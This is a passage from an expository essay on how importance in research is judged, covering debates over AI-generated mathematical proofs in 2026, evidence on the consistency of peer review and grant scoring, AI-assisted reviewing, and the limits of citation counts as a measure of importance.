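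In theoretical computer science, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, picked out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. He also listed a faster way to multiply large whole numbers and compute Fourier transforms, which broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. The new method replaces a factor of log n with log n to a power of about 0.9999999999999. For a billion numbers, leaving constant factors aside, that saves less than one step. Aaronson did not expect anyone to use the algorithm soon, but he thought that critics who harped on this misunderstood how mathematics progresses.

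The release was also evidence against the worry that checking narrows the choice of problems. In July, Romik had expected AI breakthroughs over the next year to be fairly short and mostly counterexamples or rare objects. Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. Checking results with a program that tests objects favours questions about objects, but a proof assistant can also check general theorems, so a better check can widen the range of questions.

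None of these people rated all 372 problems, so it is unclear how many of the results are peripheral. Terence Tao had complained in a lecture that companies announce their successes and not their failures, which Adamczewski and Bloom compare to giving a numerator without a denominator. For October, the total of about 4,000 attempts at least gives a rough success rate, but Wilton objected that OpenAI had not explained how it selected the problems. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, adds that outsiders could not tell how the system worked, or whether its success would carry over to subjects where results can't be checked so cleanly.

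### Are solutions what mathematicians want?

Some of the strongest objections came from people who accepted that AI was solving major problems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration on 11 September 2026 that he and 24 other Fields medallists had signed. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy fertile ground.

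This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people or systems aim at it. A person who solved a famous problem almost always had to understand something new, and then spent years explaining it to others, so mathematicians could treat the solution as a sign of new understanding. An AI system can produce a solution without giving anyone that understanding.

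Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that this should bother people who only want answers. Without understanding, they can't work out which question they need answered, so an answer on its own is rarely what they need. Cohn thinks an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all", and gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's papers on the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Even if that proof is valid, other mathematicians have been unable to follow it fully, and it has had much less influence than a proof of the conjecture should.

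By contrast, Cohn spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved. He was glad, because her solution gave him and others new things to work on.

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) made a similar case nearly five months before the declaration. It begins with William Thurston's remark that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, "not theorems, by themselves". David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, offers his own work as evidence. The theorem he ranks second among his results was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding a language for it. One of those definitions later helped him settle a well-known conjecture. That result made his reputation, but the paper that introduced the definition never appeared in a journal. Bessis complains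 that mathematicians give "zero points" for definitions.

In *Disgusted by AI?*, Marcus Zibrowius (2026), a professor in Düsseldorf, thinks the complaint should be aimed at mathematicians, because AI companies are following the rules that mathematicians set. He dismisses talk of a culture of shared understanding as a "feel-good fairy-tale". Jobs and grants have gone to people who proved new theorems first, and hardly anyone wins funding to explain an old proof better. He describes an eminent colleague who worked through the summer holidays to publish a construction that an AI model had suggested, for fear that somebody else would ask the model the same question.

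Zibrowius is probably right about the rewards, but his essay ends by suggesting that the priorities may have been wrong. A field could benefit from rewarding first proofs for a century because first proofs and understanding usually came together. The reward becomes a problem when proofs come without understanding, which the medallists say has happened.

Others have proposed different rewards. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would subtract from a paper everything that standard AI tools can reproduce and give credit for what remains, such as choosing the problem, creating a concept or reformulating the question. Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, builds on Thurston to redefine a mathematician as someone who works on human understanding of mathematics. Both proposals would require correctness but reward something else that is harder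 to measure than correctness.

András Juhász of Oxford sees much less to regret. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that research should enlarge public knowledge, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries. He imagines cancer researchers who value the experience of running experiments so much that they turn down a cure AI could find in weeks. If mathematicians want to keep AI away from certain problems, he argues, either solving those problems has no value for the public or the ban works against the public good. He also expects solved problems to lead to deeper questions, as they always have.

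Juhász's dilemma is a good argument against a ban, but Cohn and the medallists object instead to solutions that arrive without the explanation that makes them useful. Juhász assumes that the AI will provide a proof people can read, but the evidence for that so far is mixed. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, found OpenAI's proof impossible to read without the help of AI, though she also thought there was a lot to learn from it. After GPT-6 Astra solved the 1931 problem, Bloom recast the argument in terms of lattices, a more natural setting for it, and posted a detailed sketch. People understood the proof for the unit distance problem well enough to improve on it within weeks.

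These examples suggest that people can recover the understanding, at least when a result is important enough for experts to spend the time. It is less clear whether they could, or would want to, do so for hundreds of results at once. Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral researcher, worries in Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026) that brilliant results will pile up while fewer people have the motivation or ability to understand them.

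### Should authors hold back dull results?

If experts' attention is scarce, authors could save some of it by not publishing every result that passes a check. Hugo Duminil-Copin (2026), one of the medallists who signed the declaration, asks in *Care for a little more AI?* whether mathematicians need, or should welcome, a rapid spread of AI-generated proofs. He accepts that some problems have urgent applications and that AI will help with those. On other problems, authors might agree to hold back results that are correct but uninteresting.

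Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 correct theorems, of which 20 would matter to other mathematicians, and an expert needs a day to judge each one. If the authors publish everything, experts need 1,000 days to find the 20. Suppose instead that the authors publish only the theorems that look interesting to them, which include 80% of the important ones and 10% of the others. Experts then have 16 + 98 = 114 theorems to read, so they work 886 fewer days but miss four important results.

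That tradeoff may be worthwhile, but authors would have to judge importance fairly well. Bloom says many people now post AI-generated papers of 100 to 200 pages that they could not check themselves, and such authors are unlikely to know which of their theorems are dull. A result that looks dull today may also become useful later.

It would be better to separate publishing a result from asking people to read it. Authors could put minor theorems in a searchable archive without announcing them. This could work because, in the early work on Erdős problems, ChatGPT found solutions in forgotten old papers. If software can find a dull theorem when somebody needs it, storing it adds very little work for mathematicians.

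Some people want much more restraint. After the October release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson replied that anyone may try to solve an open problem, and that nobody could enforce a ban once the public has access to similar models.

Tao fears a more damaging kind of restraint, in which researchers might keep promising directions to themselves. In September, in remarks that Willison (2026) quotes, he warned that even a rumour about someone's project can now set off a massive AI effort to finish it first. Such secrecy would leave fewer good questions for the field to work on, while authors with nothing to protect would keep posting dull results.

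### Who chose the questions?

AI has proved results that experts place among the most important in mathematics. This shows that a system whose output must pass a strict check can produce important work. It does not show that such a system would find important questions on its own, because people had already posed nearly all the questions involved. Erdős posed the unit distance problem, Bernhard Riemann the Riemann hypothesis, and Subhash Khot the Unique Games Conjecture. When a question is already considered important, a correct proof takes on much of that importance.

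The invented researcher that had to choose between two kinds of question avoided the central ones because it could earn more from the other kind. OpenAI's model didn't have that choice because someone had put the central questions on its list. The company also had reason to want famous problems solved, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would attract more press coverage than the solution to a forgotten exercise.

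Within a proof, however, a system does decide what to try. Moshkovitz reports that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture introduces a new code, unlike those that researchers in the area had been using. Another manuscript shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That result depends on two other new theorems from the same release. If the model chose on its own to prove those two theorems, it chose questions that mattered, although they mattered because of the larger problem, like the dye in Kitcher's example.

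Working out which lemma to prove is a real research skill. Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. But the lemma serves a goal that is already fixed, whereas Litt describes his research as mainly a search for the simplest situation that mathematicians fail to understand.

None of the results here is a clear case of an AI system posing its own question, which mathematicians then judged important. This is only weak evidence that AI cannot do it, because developers mostly asked these systems for solutions, and mathematicians may need years to recognise a good new question.

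## How well do peer reviewers recognise important work?

Fields usually judge importance through peer review. A journal, conference or funder asks a few specialists to read a piece of work, decide whether it is sound and whether it matters, and advise on whether to accept it.

Reviewers often have to give a single score for both correctness and importance. At NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, the lowest score in 2021, 1 out of 10, meant "Trivial or wrong". A reviewer would therefore give the same score to a false theorem and to a correct sum of two 40-digit numbers, and someone who saw only the score could not tell whether the reviewer thought the work was wrong or trivial.

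### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS has twice tested the consistency of its peer review by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 as the conference's chairs, and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on the second, which was run in 2021 with about five times as many papers.

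| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The committees agreed on about three-quarters of the papers, mostly by rejecting them. In 2021 they disagreed on 23% of papers, compared with the 35% expected if they had accepted the same number at random. But when one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it only about half the time.

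The committees agreed even less on which papers deserved special attention. NeurIPS selects a few papers for talks or "spotlights", partly based on how much they would interest a broad audience, which is close to judging whether they matter. In 2021 one set of committees chose 29 of the duplicated papers and the other set chose 25. Only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. The committees made 48 spotlight recommendations, and in 26 of them the other committee wanted to reject the paper.

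Only some of the disagreement was about importance. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews for papers on which the two had disagreed. In 48% of their answers, the leaders called the paper borderline. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a similar earlier paper that the other had missed, so they disagreed about correctness or novelty. In other cases, they disagreed about how valuable the contribution was.

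The 2014 data allow a more direct comparison, because reviewers answered a separate question about impact. They had to say whether the work might have a major impact on some part of the field or was unlikely to have much, even if it was correct and well executed. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.55 for overall quality but only 0.27 for impact, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since a choice between two answers gives less information than a score out of 10. Even so, this is the best evidence here that reviewers find it harder to agree about importance than about overall quality.

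More recent work suggests that the problem has persisted and is hard to fix by choosing different reviewers. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates a second committee to estimate the noise in decisions at ICLR, another machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. With three reviewers per paper, its method reproduces the 23% disagreement at NeurIPS in 2021. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian funders and found mostly small associations between disagreement and factors such as reviewers' experience, their expertise and the research area.

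### Telling great proposals from good ones

Reviewers of grant applications judge work that nobody has done yet. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of medical research. They had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 real applications and found no agreement among the reviewers about the quality of the applications.

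Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, a university news report on the study, explains one cause. Each reviewer consistently gave worse scores to applications with more weaknesses, but reviewers differed in how much a given number of weaknesses should affect the score. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the application's content.

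All 25 applications had won NIH funding, either immediately or after revision, which weakens the conclusion some readers drew that grant review is arbitrary. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee point out in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity* that reviewers will always seem to agree less when the weak applications are missing.

Suppose the true quality of applications follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and each reviewer's score adds an independent error with a variance of 2. The correlation between two reviewers' scores is then 1/(1 + 2), or about 0.33. If we keep only the best fifth of the applications, their true quality has a variance of about 0.22, and the correlation falls to 0.22/2.22, or 0.10, even though the reviewers are as accurate as before. With only 25 applications, an estimated correlation of zero would not be surprising.

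Erosheva and colleagues measured how well reviewers agreed on 72 applications for biomedical research, each with three reviewers. The correlation between individual reviewers was 0.37 across the whole set, but it was sometimes zero for small groups of top applications. The same researchers later found a correlation of 0.34 for 2,076 NIH applications. Averaging the scores of three such reviewers gives a respectable reliability of 3 × 0.34/(1 + 2 × 0.34), or about 0.61.

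So reviewers can separate strong proposals from weak ones, but they have trouble ranking the strong ones. A funder that can afford only one application in ten mostly needs that ranking. Erosheva and colleagues add that reviewers in these studies were scoring applications against the full range of quality. Reviewers might make finer distinctions if asked to compare only the best applications.

### The pull of the journal's name

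In *The Assessment of Science*, Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki (2013) used two collections of expert scores to test whether experts judge research better once it is finished and published. One covered 716 papers from research that the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, had helped to fund, with two independent scores for each paper. The other covered 5,811 papers from Faculty of 1000, a service in which experts recommend papers in biology and medicine. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki did not define merit, but thought that experts' scores probably depended largely on how important a paper seemed.

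The two Wellcome experts gave a paper the same score 47% of the time, compared with the 40% expected by chance. The correlation between their scores was 0.36. Each expert's score had a stronger correlation, 0.48, with the journal's impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations its recent papers receive. The impact factor therefore predicted an expert's score better than the other expert's score did.

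Favouring papers from prestigious journals would be reasonable if the best journals published the best papers. To separate merit from reputation, Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki compared Faculty of 1000 papers that had each received between 90 and 110 citations. Experts called papers from journals with an impact factor above 20 "exceptional" about ten times as often as papers from journals with an impact factor below 10. After adjusting for impact factor, the correlation between the two Wellcome experts' scores fell to 0.15.

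The comparison suggests that the experts were biased, but cannot prove it. Two papers with 100 citations each may still differ in merit, and the editors of the more selective journal may have noticed the difference. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki estimate that the error in the experts' scores had about twice the variance of merit itself if the journal's name did not influence the experts, and about five times if the link between scores and impact factor was entirely due to bias.

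### Predicting which work will be influential

Several studies have compared reviewers' scores with later outcomes, usually citation counts. The largest covers more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. The NIH gives each application a percentile score, where 0 is the best. Among applicants with similar records, a score about 10 points worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations to the resulting papers and about 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%. Reviewers apparently recognised something in the proposals beyond the applicants' reputations.

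Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and were much more pessimistic about the scores. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these grants, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. If we took one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score only about 54% of the time. Some 17% of the grants with a perfect score of 0 produced no citations.

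These results are compatible. By Fang and colleagues' own estimate, a grant with a score of 5 would receive about 96 more citations than one with a score of 15, or about 9.6 per percentile point. That is a large difference, since the median grant received about 128. But citations vary so widely among grants that the difference in scores is little help in choosing between any two. Fang and colleagues suspect that a rise in citation rates over the years explains part of the link between scores and citations. But the original analysis found much the same link among grants that the same committee had judged in the same year.

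Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations for the NeurIPS papers of 2014 seven years later. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between quality scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation for the separate impact score was slightly higher, at 0.16. Reviewers' stated confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, at 0.25. They suggest that a clearly written paper makes its reviewers confident and also attracts citations.

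They also traced 680 of the rejected papers, for which the correlation between quality scores and citations was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than at picking out strong ones. That fits the results for grants, but the accepted papers also had a narrower range of scores, which would reduce the correlation for them anyway. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

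Journals have similarly missed important work. Physics Today's *journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* summarises a study by Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero of 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals accepted 62, and other journals eventually published 757 of the rest. The 62 received more citations on average, but the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers. Editors rejected 12 of those 14 without sending them to reviewers.

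The journals could plausibly have rejected all 14 of the most cited papers by chance. They accepted only 62 of the 819 papers that reached print, or 7.6%. If those 62 had been chosen at random, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that they included none of the 14. The result is good evidence that the journals were not especially skilled at finding the most cited papers, but it doesn't show that they were biased against them.

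Editors and reviewers are often right about the typical paper they reject, but much less reliable about the rare one that turns out to be exceptional. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that manuscripts one journal had rejected later gained only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that published them. If most of a field's progress comes from a few exceptional results, wrongly rejecting those could do the most harm.

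### Do reviewers turn down new ideas?

Reviewers may miss important work because they distrust anything unfamiliar. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 researchers, without revealing the applicants' names. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its pairs of subject keywords had never appeared together in earlier papers.

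A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel proposals did worse. Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own specialities, by up to 1.1 points on a 10-point scale. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more of a proposal's faults, and that reviewers misjudge ideas from outside the established approach. They could not rule out the simpler explanation that highly novel projects have worse prospects on average.

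In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied more than 27,000 manuscripts at 49 journals in biology and physics. They called a manuscript novel if it cited unusual combinations of journals. The most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Among manuscripts with similar reviews, editors also favoured the more novel ones.

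Both findings can be true because reviewers of a strange proposal have to guess whether the idea will work, while reviewers of a manuscript usually see an idea that already has. Researchers whose strange ideas fail mostly don't write them up. A reviewer could therefore reasonably reject a proposal and later admire the paper that came out of it.

The studies may also cover different degrees of novelty. In the grant competition, the penalty fell on extremely novel proposals. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that journals rewarded conventional references even more than unusual ones, with the most conventional fifth of manuscripts having an advantage of 16.3 percentage points over the least conventional. A manuscript can have both qualities if most of its references are familiar and a few are surprising, which makes it similar to the moderately novel proposals that reviewers liked.

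If this is right, the bias does the most damage before research begins, because journals cannot publish novel results from work that no one funded. But neither study shows how many of the unusual ideas deserved support.

### Grading the graders

Most studies of reviewers' accuracy compare their judgments with citation counts. Citations are a proxy for importance, so a low correlation could mean that reviewers judge badly, that citations measure importance badly, or both.

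Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki estimated that chance and other errors in citation counts have at least 1.5 times the variance of merit. If so, even a perfect judge of merit would reach a correlation with citations of only √(1/2.5), or about 0.63. Their higher estimate, for papers within the same journal, would lower this maximum to about 0.39. The correlation of 0.16 for NeurIPS impact scores is still poor compared with these limits, but less so than compared with a maximum of 1. The estimates also assume that experts and citations reflect the same underlying merit, which is itself in doubt.

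Other errors make reviewers look better than they are. A favourable review can itself increase a paper's citations by putting it in a prominent journal, where more people will see and cite it. Studies of papers that appeared in more than one journal have found that the copy in the more prominent journal tends to receive more citations.

Disagreement between panels is stronger evidence because it does not depend on citations. It also sets an upper limit on how accurate a panel can be. Each panel's score depends partly on what any similar panel would have seen in the paper and partly on who the reviewers were. Only the first part can correlate with the paper's importance. If two panels' scores have a correlation of r, neither panel's scores can have a correlation above √r with importance. This holds for any definition of importance that does not depend on which reviewers the paper was assigned.

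For the NeurIPS impact score, r was 0.27, so the upper limit is about 0.52, compared with about 0.74 for overall quality. The true figures could be much lower. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers based on the number of references, and so agree perfectly but still choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence also argue that if mistakes are unavoidable, inconsistent ones may be better, since a good paper that one committee misjudges can succeed with the next.

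Weak correlations between reviews and citations do not establish that reviewers cannot recognise importance, and a journal that rejected a much-cited paper did not necessarily reject an important one. The novelty studies measured what reviewers and editors prefer without relying on citations, but they do not show whether those preferences are mistaken.

### AI-written papers and reviews

Most of this evidence comes from people reviewing other people's work, but authors and reviewers now both use AI. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) estimated that reviewers used AI for at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024. These reviews tended to give higher scores than other reviews of the same paper. Borderline papers with at least one AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers with none.

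*Nature* reported that by late 2025 the detection company Pangram Labs had classified about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Detection software makes mistakes, so this figure is an estimate. It also does not show whether the AI-generated reviews were worse at judging importance.

Language models make agreement between reviewers harder to interpret. If two reviewers paste a paper into the same model, they may agree because it gave both the same assessment. A future experiment with duplicate committees could then show less disagreement than in 2021, even if reviewers were no better at recognising important work.

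AI has also made polished prose a weaker sign of careful thought for reviewers who relied on it. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* that more complex writing used to go with a better chance of publication, but that this relationship reversed among manuscripts written with AI help.

If conferences respond to a rise in competent submissions by accepting a smaller share, selection could also become more arbitrary, even if human reviewers kept their present skill and had time to read everything. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the committees' choices in 2021, at an acceptance rate of about 23%, produced 35% less disagreement than random choice would have. If the conference had accepted only the papers chosen for talks and spotlights, about 3% of the total, disagreement would have been only 8% lower than under random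 choice.

### Separating soundness from importance

Some institutions have stopped asking reviewers for a single verdict. PLOS ONE, an online journal launched in 2006, asks them only whether a paper is technically sound and leaves its importance to readers. In 2012 *Open Evaluation* welcomed this as likely to make review more objective, but noted that few readers were using the journal's tools for rating and commenting on papers. The policy removes a judgement that reviewers make inconsistently and lets authors publish sound results that look dull, but readers still need another way to find out which of those results matter.

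eLife, a journal of biology and medicine, keeps both judgements and reports them separately. Since 2023 it has published every paper that it sends for review, along with a short assessment. Reviewers and editors describe a paper's significance on a scale from "useful" to "landmark", and its evidence on a scale from "inadequate" to "exceptional". A well-supported peripheral result might be "useful" with "compelling" evidence, while a bold claim might be "fundamental" with "incomplete" evidence. The old choice between acceptance and rejection could hide that difference.

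eLife lost its impact factor over the change because Clarivate, which calculates impact factors, objected to a journal publishing papers regardless of what its reviewers concluded. Separate scales also don't make reviewers agree. NeurIPS had a separate score for impact in 2014, and its committees agreed on impact even less than on quality. If two eLife panels assessed the same papers, how often they agreed would show how far readers can trust a rating such as "landmark".

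The NIH made a similar change for grants in 2025. *What ails the NIH peer review study sections* (Marian, 2023) describes the plan, which was to have reviewers give one score for the importance of the research and another for its rigour and feasibility. Reviewers still give an overall score. Marian, a heart researcher, doubted that the plan would fix the main problem with the review committees.

### Drawing lots for grants

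If reviewers can reject weak proposals but cannot rank strong ones, a funder could have them screen out the weak ones and then choose among the rest by lottery. Fang's team and Pier's team both proposed such a partial lottery. The Health Research Council of New Zealand already used one for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas.

Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants for Explorer Grants in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. About 63% favoured the lottery for these grants, but only 40% favoured it for other kinds. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, so it had not saved them time, which is one of the savings supporters hope for.

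A lottery would also give up whatever the scores do predict. Suppose a funder has applications with scores spread evenly from 0 to 20 and can pay for half of them. The better, lower-scoring half would average 5, while a random half would average 10. At 9.6 citations per point, the lottery would lose about 48 citations per grant, when the average NIH grant in the original data had about 290. That is a real loss, although the estimate may be too high because it does not adjust for the year of each grant. It also counts only citations, and a lottery might fund novel projects that reviewers would have rejected and whose early citation counts understate their value.

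Lotteries could also help test reviewers' judgment, whether or not they pick better projects. A funder could keep the reviewers' scores, ignore them in the draw, and compare the funded projects several years later. Applications with good and bad scores would have the same chance of funding, which would remove one source of confusion in the NIH data. The funder could ask new experts to judge the results without seeing the old scores or journal names, so it would not have to rely on citations alone.

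## Do citation counts measure importance?

A citation count is the number of later papers that list a work in their references. Researchers use these counts to grade peer reviewers, and universities and funders use them to compare scientists. Counting takes little effort, and anyone with the same database can repeat it. But even an accurate count can be a poor proxy for importance, depending on why authors cite.

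### Debts and persuasion

According to one theory, associated with the sociologist Robert Merton, a reference acknowledges an intellectual debt. Scientists give away their findings and receive recognition in return, so if a paper has many citations, many other papers owe something to it. Another sociologist, Nigel Gilbert, argued in 1977 that authors use references to persuade readers, by connecting their claims with papers those readers already respect.

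Each citation adds one to a paper's citation count, whatever the reason for citing it. A biologist might cite one paper because it introduced a laboratory test that the experiment depended on, a famous review to persuade readers that the subject matters, and a rival's paper to explain why it is wrong.

Citation counts roughly measure use if authors cite mostly to credit work they relied on. If authors cite mostly to persuade, counts partly measure fame, and well-known papers attract still more citations because they are more persuasive to cite. Most authors probably do both. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, repeat Gilbert's complaint that there is no accepted theory of why scientists cite one paper and not another. They conclude that measures built on citations are hard to interpret.

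Counts also never fall, even for theorems that lost their point when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### Asking scientists which papers matter

Citation counts agree best with expert opinion when scientists judge their own work. Nassi-Calò (2014), in *Paper investigates*, describes a survey that John Ioannidis and colleagues sent to 400 of the most cited authors in biomedicine. Of the 123 who replied, only 20 (16%) said their most important paper from 2005 to 2008 was not among their ten most cited from those years, and even those 20 papers had many citations.

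Highly cited scientists may have hundreds of papers, so a list of their ten most cited that usually includes their best one is useful. But the scientists surveyed knew their own citation counts, which may have influenced their opinions of which paper was best, and the survey left out anyone whose good ideas had attracted little notice.

Agreement is much weaker when scientists judge other people's papers. For *Perception of the importance of chemistry research papers* (Borchardt, Moran and colleagues, 2018), 363 chemists looked at the 63 papers in a ten-year-old issue of a leading chemistry journal. Each chose the three papers they thought most significant, by their own definition, and the three they thought had the most citations.

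| Compared with actual citations in 2013 | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Votes for "most significant" | 0.20 |
| Votes for "most cited" | 0.33 |
| Votes for "would point out to other chemists" | 0.06 |
| The senior author's h-index, a measure of past citations | 0.47 |

The chemists expected significant papers to be well cited, since their votes on which papers were significant and which were well cited had a correlation of 0.90. But they were mostly wrong about which papers were well cited. The author's record predicted citations better than the chemists' opinion of the paper did. That is what we would expect if fame attracts citations, although good chemists may also keep writing useful papers.

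The survey is limited because most of the chemists found it through blogs and social media, and because its papers came from one issue of one selective journal. Such papers cover a narrow range of quality, which lowers any correlation. Reviewers also agree so little about importance that their votes can't settle how well citation counts measure it, even if Borchardt and colleagues are right that human judgement is closer to real significance than the counts are.

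### Fields with different habits

A paper's citation count also depends on how many references papers in its field usually list. Suppose mathematics papers list 20 references each and biology papers list 60, each field cites only itself, and neither field is growing. Every reference is a citation to another paper in the field, so the average paper would eventually receive 20 citations in mathematics and 60 in biology. Biology papers would have three times as many citations even if they were no more important.

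The size of a field doesn't affect the average number of citations per paper, but it does limit the maximum. If a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, no paper in it can gain more than 1,000 citations a year from that field. Growth also raises the average, because later papers then outnumber the ones they cite.

The usual correction is to divide a paper's citation count by the average for its field and year. If the average is 20 in mathematics and 60 in biology, a mathematics paper with 40 citations and a biology paper with 120 both score 2. But a paper on the border between the fields with 60 citations would score 3 as mathematics and 1 as biology, so somebody has to decide which field it belongs to. The correction also gives every field an average score of 1, so it cannot help governments choose between whole fields, as Weinberg wanted them to do.

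### Sleeping beauties

Some papers attract almost no attention for years and then become famous. Anthony van Raan, who studies citation statistics, named them "sleeping beauties". *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) uses a "beauty coefficient", B, to measure how far a paper fits this pattern.

To calculate B, draw a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year t up to the best one, take the height of the line, ℓₜ, subtract the citations the paper actually received, cₜ, and divide by cₜ, or by 1 if cₜ is 0. B is the sum of the results:

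B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Suppose nobody cites a paper for four years, and then eight papers cite it in year 4, its best year.

| Year after publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the line | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Citations received | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Contribution to B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Here B is 12. A paper that received 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 citations in those years would follow the line exactly and have a B of 0. If the first paper had received its eight citations only after 40 years, its B would be 156.

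Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers. One physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722 because it drew few citations until 1994 and its citations peaked in 2000. A 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson drew few citations for more than a century. Many of the highest-scoring papers eventually became important outside the discipline in which they were published. The scores show no clear gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers.

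Dramatic cases of delayed recognition are rare. Van Raan's *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) found 989,205 physics papers that nobody had cited in their first five years. Only 52, about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), which used different thresholds, puts the chance of delayed recognition at about one in a thousand for medical papers with few or no early citations.

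So neglected papers nearly always stay neglected. But these studies can identify only the neglected papers that someone eventually recognised. If nobody ever recognises an important paper, its citation record looks the same as that of an unimportant one.

Novel work is especially likely to gain citations slowly at first. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied research articles from 2001 and called a paper highly novel if it made several unusual new combinations of earlier knowledge. These papers were less likely than others to be among the top 1% by citations over short periods, but more likely to be in the long run. Most of their extra citations came from outside their own field. Evaluators often count only the first two or three years of citations, so they would tend to miss papers that later become highly cited.

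*Bias against novelty in science* also found that the highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors 18% lower than those of comparable papers. This seems to conflict with the evidence that journals in biology and physics favour novel manuscripts, but the two studies measure novelty differently, and researchers may send unusual papers to less prestigious journals. Novel papers also varied more in how often they were cited, so plenty of them received few citations.

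### Why methods papers come first

The most cited papers in history are mostly about techniques. Nassi-Calò summarises a *Nature* analysis of the top 100, which had between about 12,000 and 305,000 citations each in 2014. Most described biological or biochemical methods, and others were about statistics or software. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA had only about 5,000 citations, and the paper that reported the hole in the ozone layer had 1,871.

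This century's list is similar. The most cited papers since 2000 are about AI, research methods, cancer statistics and software, according to *《自然》独家发文：21 世纪被引用最多的文章* (张, 2025), a Chinese account of a later *Nature* analysis. Papers reporting the first mRNA vaccines, CRISPR gene editing, the Higgs boson and gravitational waves are all missing. One exception is a 2004 paper on graphene that led to a Nobel Prize.

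Methods papers are cited often because an author who uses a technique has a clear reason to cite its source every time. But a great discovery can lose citations once it becomes textbook knowledge. Biologists, for example, no longer cite Watson and Crick when they mention the double helix. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation".

The methods papers do matter. Like the dye in Kitcher's example, a technique gets its significance from the questions it helps to answer, and one that scientists have used 300,000 times has probably helped to answer many. Poincaré valued facts that can be used many times, so he might have approved of the list. But if citation counts measured importance, a protein test would matter 60 times as much as the structure of DNA, and few people would say that it does.

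### An index of disruption

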